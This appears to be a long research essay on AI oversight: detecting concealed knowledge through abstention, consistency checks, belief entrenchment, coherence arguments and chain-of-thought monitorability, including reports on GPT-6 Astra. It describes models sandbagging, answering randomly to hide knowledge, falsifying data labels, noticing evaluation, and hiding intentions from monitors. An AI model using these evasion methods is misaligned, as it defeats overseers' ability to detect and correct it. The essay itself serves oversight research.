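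A model that abstains to conceal what it knows stands out under right-or-wrong grading, because abstaining never improves its score. The reformed grading, which discourages false answers, makes this concealment a little harder to detect, because well-behaved models also abstain often.

Kalai and colleagues propose an audit for behavioural calibration that would also catch some of this. It asks the same questions at several confidence thresholds, t, and compares the rates of right and wrong answers. At t = 0 wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model should always guess, and a model that still abstains is ignoring its instructions. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that knows none of the answers will get about 50 right by guessing. If a model deliberately picks wrong answers, it will score far below 50, which it can only do if it knows the right ones.

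A carefully deceptive model would choose its answers at random and score about 50, the same as a model that lacks the knowledge. To detect the deception, overseers would need evidence other than the model's answers. Models that internally represent whether a problem is solvable may also represent whether they have the answer. If so, overseers could detect when a model outputs "I don't know" despite an internal signal that it has the answer. Researchers would have to confirm that this signal exists for dangerous knowledge and that abstention training doesn't weaken it.

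## Consistency and belief updating

Overseers can measure a model's calibration only on questions whose answers they eventually learn, but they can check its consistency without knowing the answers. If a model predicts that a bridge will probably hold and, when the question is reworded, that it will probably collapse, an engineer knows that one prediction is wrong before the bridge carries any traffic.

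### What has to agree

A model should at least give the same answer when someone rewords a question. Its probabilities should also obey the rules of probability, because an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that a bill will pass and 0.6 to the claim that it won't. The agent then considers 0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the bill passes, and also for a bet that pays 1 if it fails. It buys both for 1.20, exactly one pays out, and it loses 0.20 either way. If both probabilities were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two bets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1, so the agent would again lose 0.20.

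Consistency also applies to changes of belief over time. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of an infection at 40% and thinks a test is equally likely to come back positive or negative. If a positive result would raise her estimate to 60%, a negative one has to lower it to 20%, because the average of her possible later estimates must equal her present one. If she expected to end up at 50% on average, she should already be at 50%. This is the martingale condition:

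E[later belief | present belief] = present belief

The evidence may still move her a long way. She just can't know the direction in advance.

### Finding mistakes without the answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using consistency rules to test models whose decisions nobody can grade. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the check does not show which.

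"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate was 0%. An amateur who couldn't have judged the move can still see from these estimates that the engine made a mistake. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

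The language models of 2023 were much less consistent. These are the shares of forecasting questions on which they violated a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a sporting record or a running total never move backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
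| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. GPT-4 did much better on the simpler rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, so some kinds of consistency may improve sooner than others as models become more capable. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it denied bail, then approved it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

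To compare violations of different rules, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured each one by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives a probability p to a claim and q to its negation, the violation is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a V of about 0.01, the limit for passing. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the required total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a V of about 0.057 because the same error counts for more near certainty. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks. The 0.01 limit is stricter than the one in the table, so these figures don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.

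Some consistency checks predict accuracy well. The best one tests whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B). Across forecasters, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The models' error rates on the MMLU exam correlated with it at only 0.55 and 0.38. The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited set of forecasters and attribute part of the pattern to better models being both more accurate and more consistent. So consistency probably rises with general capability, and a high score is some evidence that a forecaster is good but only weak evidence that consistency made it good.

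An overseer can still use consistency checks to compare forecasters long before anyone knows who was right. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The same approach suits philosophy and strategy, and the conceptual reasoning index already includes a consistency test.

### Predictable changes of mind

Checks on single forecasts miss biased reasoning that ends in a tidy set of probabilities. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore tested how beliefs change while a model reasons. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the written reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a claim at each step. They then fitted a line:

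change in belief = constant + M × earlier belief

If the martingale condition holds, the slope M is zero. A positive M means beliefs that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start low. With M = 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves on average 5 percentage points further upwards than one that starts at 30%. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, and it resembles confirmation bias in people.

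The experiments covered six models, three instructions and three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 for contested opinions from an online debating forum. Telling the models to think critically barely helped overall, lowering the average from 0.075 without any instruction to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the scores differed significantly from zero, though those measurements were noisier.

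In forecasting, predictions were worse when the score M was further from zero. The models did slightly better than always answering 50% when M was near zero, and slightly worse when it was about 0.04. He et al. describe the link as causal, but they compared existing models and prompts, so a third factor could explain it. They found no such link for conference decisions on papers, which they attribute to inconsistency in those decisions.

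A model that ignored all evidence would get a perfect score (M = 0), because its belief would never change. A model might also look entrenched because it states a firm opinion cautiously at first and commits to it later. The score is most useful alongside a test of accuracy or of whether the model responds to strong new evidence at all.

### Training a model to be consistent

Early attempts to make models more consistent had narrow effects. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. The forecasts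 became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

This means the capability externality was small, which is good for safety. It also casts doubt on whether consistency is one general property that developers can train.

Consistency training uses a model's own behaviour as the standard. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the researchers recorded a model's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, then trained it to respond the same way when the user added a remark favouring a wrong answer. They tested the trained model on new questions from MMLU, with and without such remarks.

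Irpan and colleagues did not calculate a differential benefit, but their results allow a rough estimate. Among the five models before training, resistance to the user's wrong answer was about 1.1 points higher for each extra point on MMLU, so β is about 1.1 in the formula D = ΔS − β·ΔC.

| Model | Resists the wrong answer, before and after | MMLU, before and after | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% | 12.1 |
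| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% | 4.5 |

Five models are too few to estimate the slope reliably, but MMLU scores changed so little that almost any plausible slope gives a positive D. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.3 of the 4.5 points come only from its lower MMLU score. The test also used the same kind of pressure as the training, so it doesn't show that the models would resist, say, a user who argues with them for an hour.

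The same method can also be used against jailbreaks, by training models to refuse a disguised harmful request as they had refused the plain one. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. A second method, which trains the model's internal activations for the disguised request to match those for the plain one, caused fewer needless refusals on that set, but 52.2% of the jailbreaks still worked.

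### Consistent errors and consistent lies

A system can be perfectly consistent and wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on negation and rewording, and so does one that gives a false claim 90% and its negation 10%. Training can also remove a contradiction by changing the correct answer. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they trained only on requests that the model had refused when asked plainly.

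Training a model to be consistent can make its deception harder to detect. Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might expose lies, because they assumed that true answers are easier to keep consistent. Suppose an overseer suspects that a model deleted a log file and asks about it in five separate conversations, worded differently each time. If the model is lying, it has to invent the same story five times without seeing its other answers, whereas an honest model only has to report what happened. A lying model is less likely to contradict itself if it has been trained to give the same answer however a question is phrased.

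Consistency training could therefore weaken one of the tools overseers use to catch a deceptive planner. None of these experiments tested for that, or for the concern raised on WX Blog that more consistent probabilities might lead to more deception.

Using consistency checks only to test a model doesn't change the model, so it doesn't make a deceptive planner more capable. If developers also train the model on those checks, a later pass is less informative, since the model may have learned to satisfy those particular rules. Developers can limit this problem by reserving some rules and topics for testing.

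The effect on timing depends on whether developers use consistency checks to test forecasters or to train them. As tests, the checks can give safety research some of the quick feedback it lacks. Paleka and colleagues suggest that developers could also train forecasters on the checks, after weighing the risks and benefits for safety. If this training worked better than it did in their first attempts, it would improve long-range planning for any goal.

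### From consistent beliefs to consistent goals

Some people expect consistency to make AI more dangerous by making it pursue goals more single-mindedly. They rely on coherence arguments, which extend the idea of a sure loss from beliefs to preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. It will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers, and after three swaps it has its original fruit and three cents less. According to these arguments, any agent that does not act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) risks losses like this. People who make the arguments conclude that advanced AIs will act as maximisers because they will avoid such losses. Many of them add that these maximisers would probably seek power and resist being shut down. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, a collection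 of posts, includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the first step. The Dutch book results show that breaking the rules of probability exposes an agent to a sure loss, but they constrain only its beliefs, not its preferences. The best-known theorem about preferences, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. It does not show that an agent that violates them will lose anything.

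Thornley focused on completeness, which requires that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

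Such an agent might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid being exploited this way by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. If its preferences aren't circular and it knows in advance which trades it will face, this rule never makes it act against those preferences, so it can avoid the loss without becoming a maximiser.

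Some critics replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too demanding, and that it is enough to show that avoiding some kinds of self-defeating behaviour produces some kinds of coherence. His example is still a good reason not to assume that a competent AI must maximise a single goal. Even an agent that maximises expected utility need not be dangerous, since almost any behaviour maximises something. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises its number of twitches. AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* lists two posts on whether coherence arguments imply goal-directed behaviour. Going by their titles, Rohin Shah argues that they do not entail it, while Katja Grace argues that they imply a force towards it. Both could be right if the force exists but is weak or slow.

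A system can also have consistent beliefs without consistent preferences, or the reverse. A weather model could obey every rule of probability without having any preferences. Leela Chess Zero keeps winning games even though its evaluations sometimes contradict each other.

Language models may be developing more consistent preferences without being specially trained to do so. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data, and that this coherence increases with scale. If so, refusing to train models to have consistent beliefs would not stop them from acquiring consistent preferences.

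It is an open question whether training a model to have consistent beliefs also makes its preferences consistent. The experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini suggest that the effect would be small, since gains on one rule of probability did not reliably carry over even to another rule. But Irpan and colleagues trained models' behavior, including which requests they refuse, and that is closer to preferences. Researchers could train a model only on probability rules, then offer it choices between pairs of outcomes and count how often its preferences are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They would also need to test whether the model had become more inclined to resist correction, because a model with consistent preferences might consistently prefer to obey its overseers.

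### Will the failures of advanced AI be consistent?

A deceptive planner has to stay on course through many steps, so it matters whether capable models go wrong in a systematic way or at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

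In science questions, programming tasks and tests of safety-related attitudes, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. This may be partly because models reason longer about hard questions and then guess. But even among attempts at the same question, errors were more incoherent in longer attempts than in shorter ones, though both were about equally accurate.

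Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as incoherent or more so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They say this makes it more important to study badly chosen training goals, because errors caused by those goals would remain even if the model's other errors disappeared.

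Critics thought the conclusion went too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper confuses its technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one. A member of the research team agreed in a comment that the term had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team had not studied whether a model's errors within a single conversation fit together, which is closer to what a deceptive plan requires. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested.

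Some of the effect of size could be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model passes a programming test with probability p, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of this total, is therefore p. On such a test, a model's incoherence score rises as the model improves, from zero if it always fails to 90% if it passes 90% of the time.

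The measure is therefore weak evidence of whether a capable model could carry out a long plan, which depends more on the absolute amount of random error than on its share of total error. If a plan has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan in about 36% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 82%. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced random error in o4-mini, but they point out that this is often impossible in the real world, where actions can't be undone. Developers will try to make each step more reliable anyway, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks, and a deceptive planner would benefit from the same reliability.

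## Legible reasoning and what it adds to oversight

Legible reasoning mostly benefits the overseer who reads it, whereas reliability helps an agent achieve its own goals, whatever they are. If an engineer can follow why a model plans to delete a folder, she can stop an honest mistake, and she may also notice a deceptive plan. In the break-even rule, catching honest mistakes adds to B, the benefit if the model is aligned. H, the added risk if the model is misaligned, could be negative, because legible reasoning discloses information to the overseer and does little to improve the model's private judgement.

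This makes legibility the strongest candidate of the five properties if the text shows what led the model to act, which even a clear text may not do.

### Clear text and true text

Leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Suppose a patient describes a rash and mentions that she thinks it is an allergy. Without that remark the model would have suspected an infection, but her opinion sways it and it answers "allergy". Its chain of thought could take several forms:

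- It writes that the symptoms suggest an infection but that it will go along with the patient. This is legible, and it is also faithful, meaning that it reflects what really determined the answer.
- It gives a clear list of symptoms that fit an allergy and never mentions her opinion. This is just as legible but unfaithful.
- It records the influence of her opinion in abbreviations that no person can read. This is faithful but not legible, although another model might be able to decode it.

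Overseers care about both qualities because they want to know what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another AI model, to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a stronger monitor may detect more from the same text. It also doesn't require a complete record of the reasoning. If a model mentions in one sentence that it will fake a test result, the monitor can detect this even if the rest of the reasoning is missing.

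Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured two components of monitorability, legibility and coverage, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Coverage means that the chain of thought contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. The team wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model score both components, and checked it on chains of thought they had deliberately degraded. Several frontier models then scored high for monitorability on difficult benchmarks.

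Coverage is easier to measure than faithfulness because the grader needs only the text and the answer. But the list of allergy symptoms would score well on legibility and coverage, since a reader could conclude "allergy" from it without knowing about the patient's opinion. Emmons and colleagues offer their scores to help developers track how design decisions affect a model's ordinary reasoning. They say developers still need separate stress tests for models that try to evade oversight.

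### What overseers would miss without the reasoning

Even a faithful chain of thought may add nothing to oversight. If a model wipes a customer database, nobody needs to read its reasoning to know that something went wrong. The useful quantity is the counterfactual gain to oversight, which is what an overseer detects with the written reasoning minus what it would have detected from actions and outputs alone:

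G = M(actions, outputs and reasoning) − M(actions and outputs)

M measures detection and has to count false alarms, because otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging everything. OpenAI uses a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of good cases that it lets through. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25 on average. A monitor that sees only a model's actions might flag 50% of sabotaged code changes and let through 90% of honest ones, which gives a score of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If seeing the reasoning lets it flag 80% of the sabotage with no more false alarms, its score rises to 0.72, so G is 0.27.

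OpenAI's December 2025 suite tests monitors in three ways, using 13 evaluations with 24 environments. In intervention tests, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the model. These tests come closest to testing faithfulness. In process tests, the problem has only a few valid solutions, which human experts list beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

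In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs, so G was clearly positive for 2025 models. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The weakest result was very low monitorability in a test of whether reasoning about sycophancy is visible. This is a serious gap because users' opinions easily sway models.

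OpenAI also varied how much computing power the monitor used to watch the model o4-mini. The monitor's predictions improved faster with more computing power when it could read the chain of thought than when it couldn't. Overseers who have to rely on a weaker model to check a stronger one can therefore partly make up for the difference by letting the weaker model reason for longer.

In another experiment, researchers asked models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors generally did better when they also saw the follow-up responses, and they gained more from the new chain of thought than from the new answer alone. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming with the user but revealed more in their reasoning. The results are preliminary, but the method is practical because an overseer needs to use it only on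 the cases she wants to investigate.

The gain varies with the kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating by themselves. Reasoning helps most where a bad action looks like an honest mistake. If an AI runs safety experiments for its developers and gets poor results, it may lack the skill or be underperforming on purpose, and its code could look the same in both cases. Its reasoning might show the difference. A deceptive planner benefits most from this kind of misbehaviour, so a modest average for G could hide a large gain where overseers need it most.

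More text can also mislead a monitor. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried a shortcut and then undid it, and the monitor flagged this as cheating even though the finished work didn't contain the shortcut. A monitor can therefore be more likely to flag a model that openly considers a bad option than one that never mentions it.

### The cost of keeping reasoning on the page

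OpenAI gives two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative. First, training does not penalise the model for what it writes there, so the model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning. Second, training favours text that helps the model reach a good answer, so on a hard problem the text has to include reasoning the model uses to reach that answer. The second reason weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

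Larger models are more likely to be able to reason without writing out their steps, because they do more computation for each word they write. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It compared how easy the models were to monitor when they scored equally on difficult tests in those fields. A small model that reasoned at length could match the score of a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor.

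The small model needs more computing power per answer. A developer who spent the same extra power on letting the large model reason for longer would get slightly better answers. OpenAI calls the capability she gives up by choosing the small model a "monitorability tax". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model would solve 80% of problems with a monitoring score of 0.60, and the small one 78% with a score of 0.75. Choosing the small model would then lower capability by 2 percentage points and raise the monitoring score by 0.15. This gain is a differential benefit, since none of it comes from greater capability.

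These results support an assumption behind the handoff plans, that a smaller model does more of its reasoning in text people can read. But they come from a single experiment in which OpenAI trained each model once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tax could be higher on unfamiliar work. The comparison didn't include waiting time, which matters to a customer who wants an answer in seconds.

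OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement-learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then hardly changed, but the company warned that much larger runs might still reduce it.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In mid-2025, researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a position paper that, as Gizmodo recounts, called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and the European Union's code of practice has since called for developers to file this information with the EU's AI Office.

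OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought much better than earlier models and is less likely to write down incriminating information. This supersedes a reassuring result from earlier in 2026, which OpenAI published as *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The result was reassuring because a model that cannot shape its written reasoning on request probably cannot tidy it up for an overseer either.

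The ordinary monitoring tests, in which nobody asks the model to hide anything, compare Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

The counterfactual gain, G, shrank because overseers now detect less when they see everything and more when they see only actions. A fall in G would be harmless if it came only from more transparent actions, because overseers would then need the reasoning less. Here it is a loss because total detection also fell.

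Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and more often writes almost nothing. At medium reasoning effort, it scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly every environment. In several environments, the gap mostly closed when the monitor read longer chains of similar length from both models.

The gap did not close in other environments. In one, a patient states an opinion while asking a health question, much like the allergy example. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of it, so an overseer who read only the reasoning would have been worse informed than before. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a patient who read only the answer would have been better informed.

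Part of the improvement in the middle row of the table is also less reassuring than it looks. In one environment, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures, and monitors caught Astra more often because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI points out that Astra did not intend to hide them any less. In two other environments, the difference came mainly from monitors misreading GPT-5.6 Sol.

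Astra meanwhile did better on tests of alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks. Lower monitorability makes this figure harder to interpret. If a monitor catches 80 of a model's 100 bad actions and only 60 of its successor's 100, flags fall by a quarter although behaviour hasn't changed. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Astra's action-only scores are higher, but a company can't treat fewer flags as proof of better behaviour when its monitors detect a smaller share of misbehaviour.

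The system card describes a related difficulty for Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a very high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo could not make the same comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's chain of thought. Written reasoning is therefore useful even when it reveals no misbehaviour, since evaluators can use it to judge how far to trust their own tests.

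### Reasoning without writing

The most worrying explanation for Astra's short chains of thought is that it no longer needs long ones. When OpenAI prevented the model from reasoning in text, it could do far more than earlier models under the same restriction, including on tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room to reason in the answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold.

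GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is hard to estimate because the available benchmarks are becoming too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks in its collection, while GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four. To get any estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, unlike the near-perfect scores on the real benchmarks.

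OpenAI does not currently plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. It also found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so a plan that requires written reasoning should still leave readable evidence. But fewer plans require written reasoning as models improve, and Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra controls its chain of thought so well. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew markedly during reinforcement learning, and it went along with the ability to work without written reasoning. The company is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause it. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra lists architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power among the reasons why written reasoning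 has become less transparent. Both findings can be true, because a model may write less for one reason and control what it writes for another. The study also found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors, so control is at most an indirect sign of danger.

Comparisons across models give mixed results for legibility. Longer reasoning makes models easier to monitor, larger size at equal capability makes them harder to monitor, and the newest model is more capable but less monitorable than the one before. Scale therefore can't be relied on to make reasoning legible. By Ren and colleagues' argument about safety benchmarks, that is a reason for safety researchers to work on legibility.

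### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Apart from its chain of thought, a model can write an explanation meant for a reader, such as a proof or a summary of its work. Training can make such explanations easier to check. The best-known experiment is by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, who trained models in three roles:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
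2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that fool the verifier.

Repeating the cycle helped the verifier learn to resist the sneaky prover's latest tricks. Using a small verifier was important because a powerful one might follow a solution that no person could. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging whether the helpful prover's solutions were correct.

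Requiring legibility could lower accuracy here too, because a prover that has to satisfy a verifier cannot use a correct solution that the verifier fails to follow. The helpful prover's accuracy rose, but to measure any loss from legibility, a developer has to train a second model for the same amount on correct answers alone and compare the two.

The human judges got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, so both honest and deceptive authors can learn what convinces a reader. As an invented example, suppose reviewers judge 70% of solutions correctly before the training. Afterwards they judge 80% correctly if the author is honest and 50% if it is deceptive. B is then 10 percentage points and H is 20, so by the break-even rule the training helps only if the probability of a deceptive author is below a third. The opening argument for legibility suggested a more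 favourable result because it assumed the text was true.

Kirchner and colleagues trained the sneaky prover specifically to fool the verifier, so they did not show that ordinary legibility training produces a skilled deceiver. The greater risk may be that developers train one by accident. The method needs solutions labeled right or wrong. Philosophy and strategy lack such labels, so developers would have to reward explanations that reviewers find convincing, and that reward doesn't distinguish a helpful prover from a sneaky one. Even without a hidden goal, the resulting model could produce the convincing but wrong plans that Demski fears.

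### Why developers shouldn't simply reward it

There is good evidence against training the chain of thought in the same way, by rewarding reasoning that looks clear and harmless. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for "bad thoughts" learned to conceal its intentions and kept misbehaving.

This makes legibility an odd case for the training test. Researchers can reward calibration and then look for side effects, but rewarding a readable chain of thought may raise the legibility score while destroying the faithfulness that makes the score useful. An experiment would have to measure G before and after training, on tasks where the researchers know what the model did. If the text became clearer while G fell, the training would have made oversight worse.

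OpenAI tries not to grade the chain of thought during training, but it has not always succeeded. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that automated graders had seen chains of thought during part of the training of some recent OpenAI models. Redwood assessed OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. For Astra, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant pressure of this kind. If that is right, keeping graders away from the reasoning is necessary but does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

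Developers have other ways to protect monitorability that don't require rewarding the model for sounding innocent. They can choose a smaller model that reasons for longer, avoid tight limits on reasoning length, or ask follow-up questions. OpenAI is also looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without giving models a reason to obscure their reasoning, and for monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its text.

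### Usefulness and incentives

Readable reasoning makes an agent more useful as well as safer. A lawyer who can follow how a model reached its conclusion can correct one bad step and keep the rest, so she can give it larger tasks. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, and the same monitoring could show them why a model fails at ordinary programming. These benefits are capability externalities, though they increase what people accomplish with the model more than what the model can do alone.

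As with flagged doubts, a company may check less if it finds the reasoning reassuring. An unfaithful chain of thought would then do more harm than having none.

Legibility looks better than conceptual reasoning in its effect on timing. In the earlier example, people who checked everything might speed up safety research tenfold, which was too little to fit 25 years of it into three months. If more legible work let them check twice as fast, they could speed it up twentyfold. That is still too little for 25 years of research, but it is enough for four years, which needs a sixteenfold speedup. More legible work therefore leaves fewer situations in which a company has to hand off research unchecked. It would also speed up the checking of capabilities research, but probably by less, because those results are easier to test without reading the argument.

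Companies will probably produce clear explanations without help from safety researchers, because customers notice whether an explanation is clear. Customers rarely learn whether it is faithful, and they don't pay for a chain of thought that helps a monitor catch the model. Long reasoning also takes money and time, which, as Инк points out, add up for a company that handles millions of requests. Commercial pressure therefore favours clear explanations and short chains of thought, which could leave overseers with well-written text and little insight into the model's reasoning.

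OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, yet it released Astra with reduced monitorability because its alignment tests had improved. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. If monitorability declines similarly in later models, OpenAI expects to soon be much less confident that its monitors would detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results.

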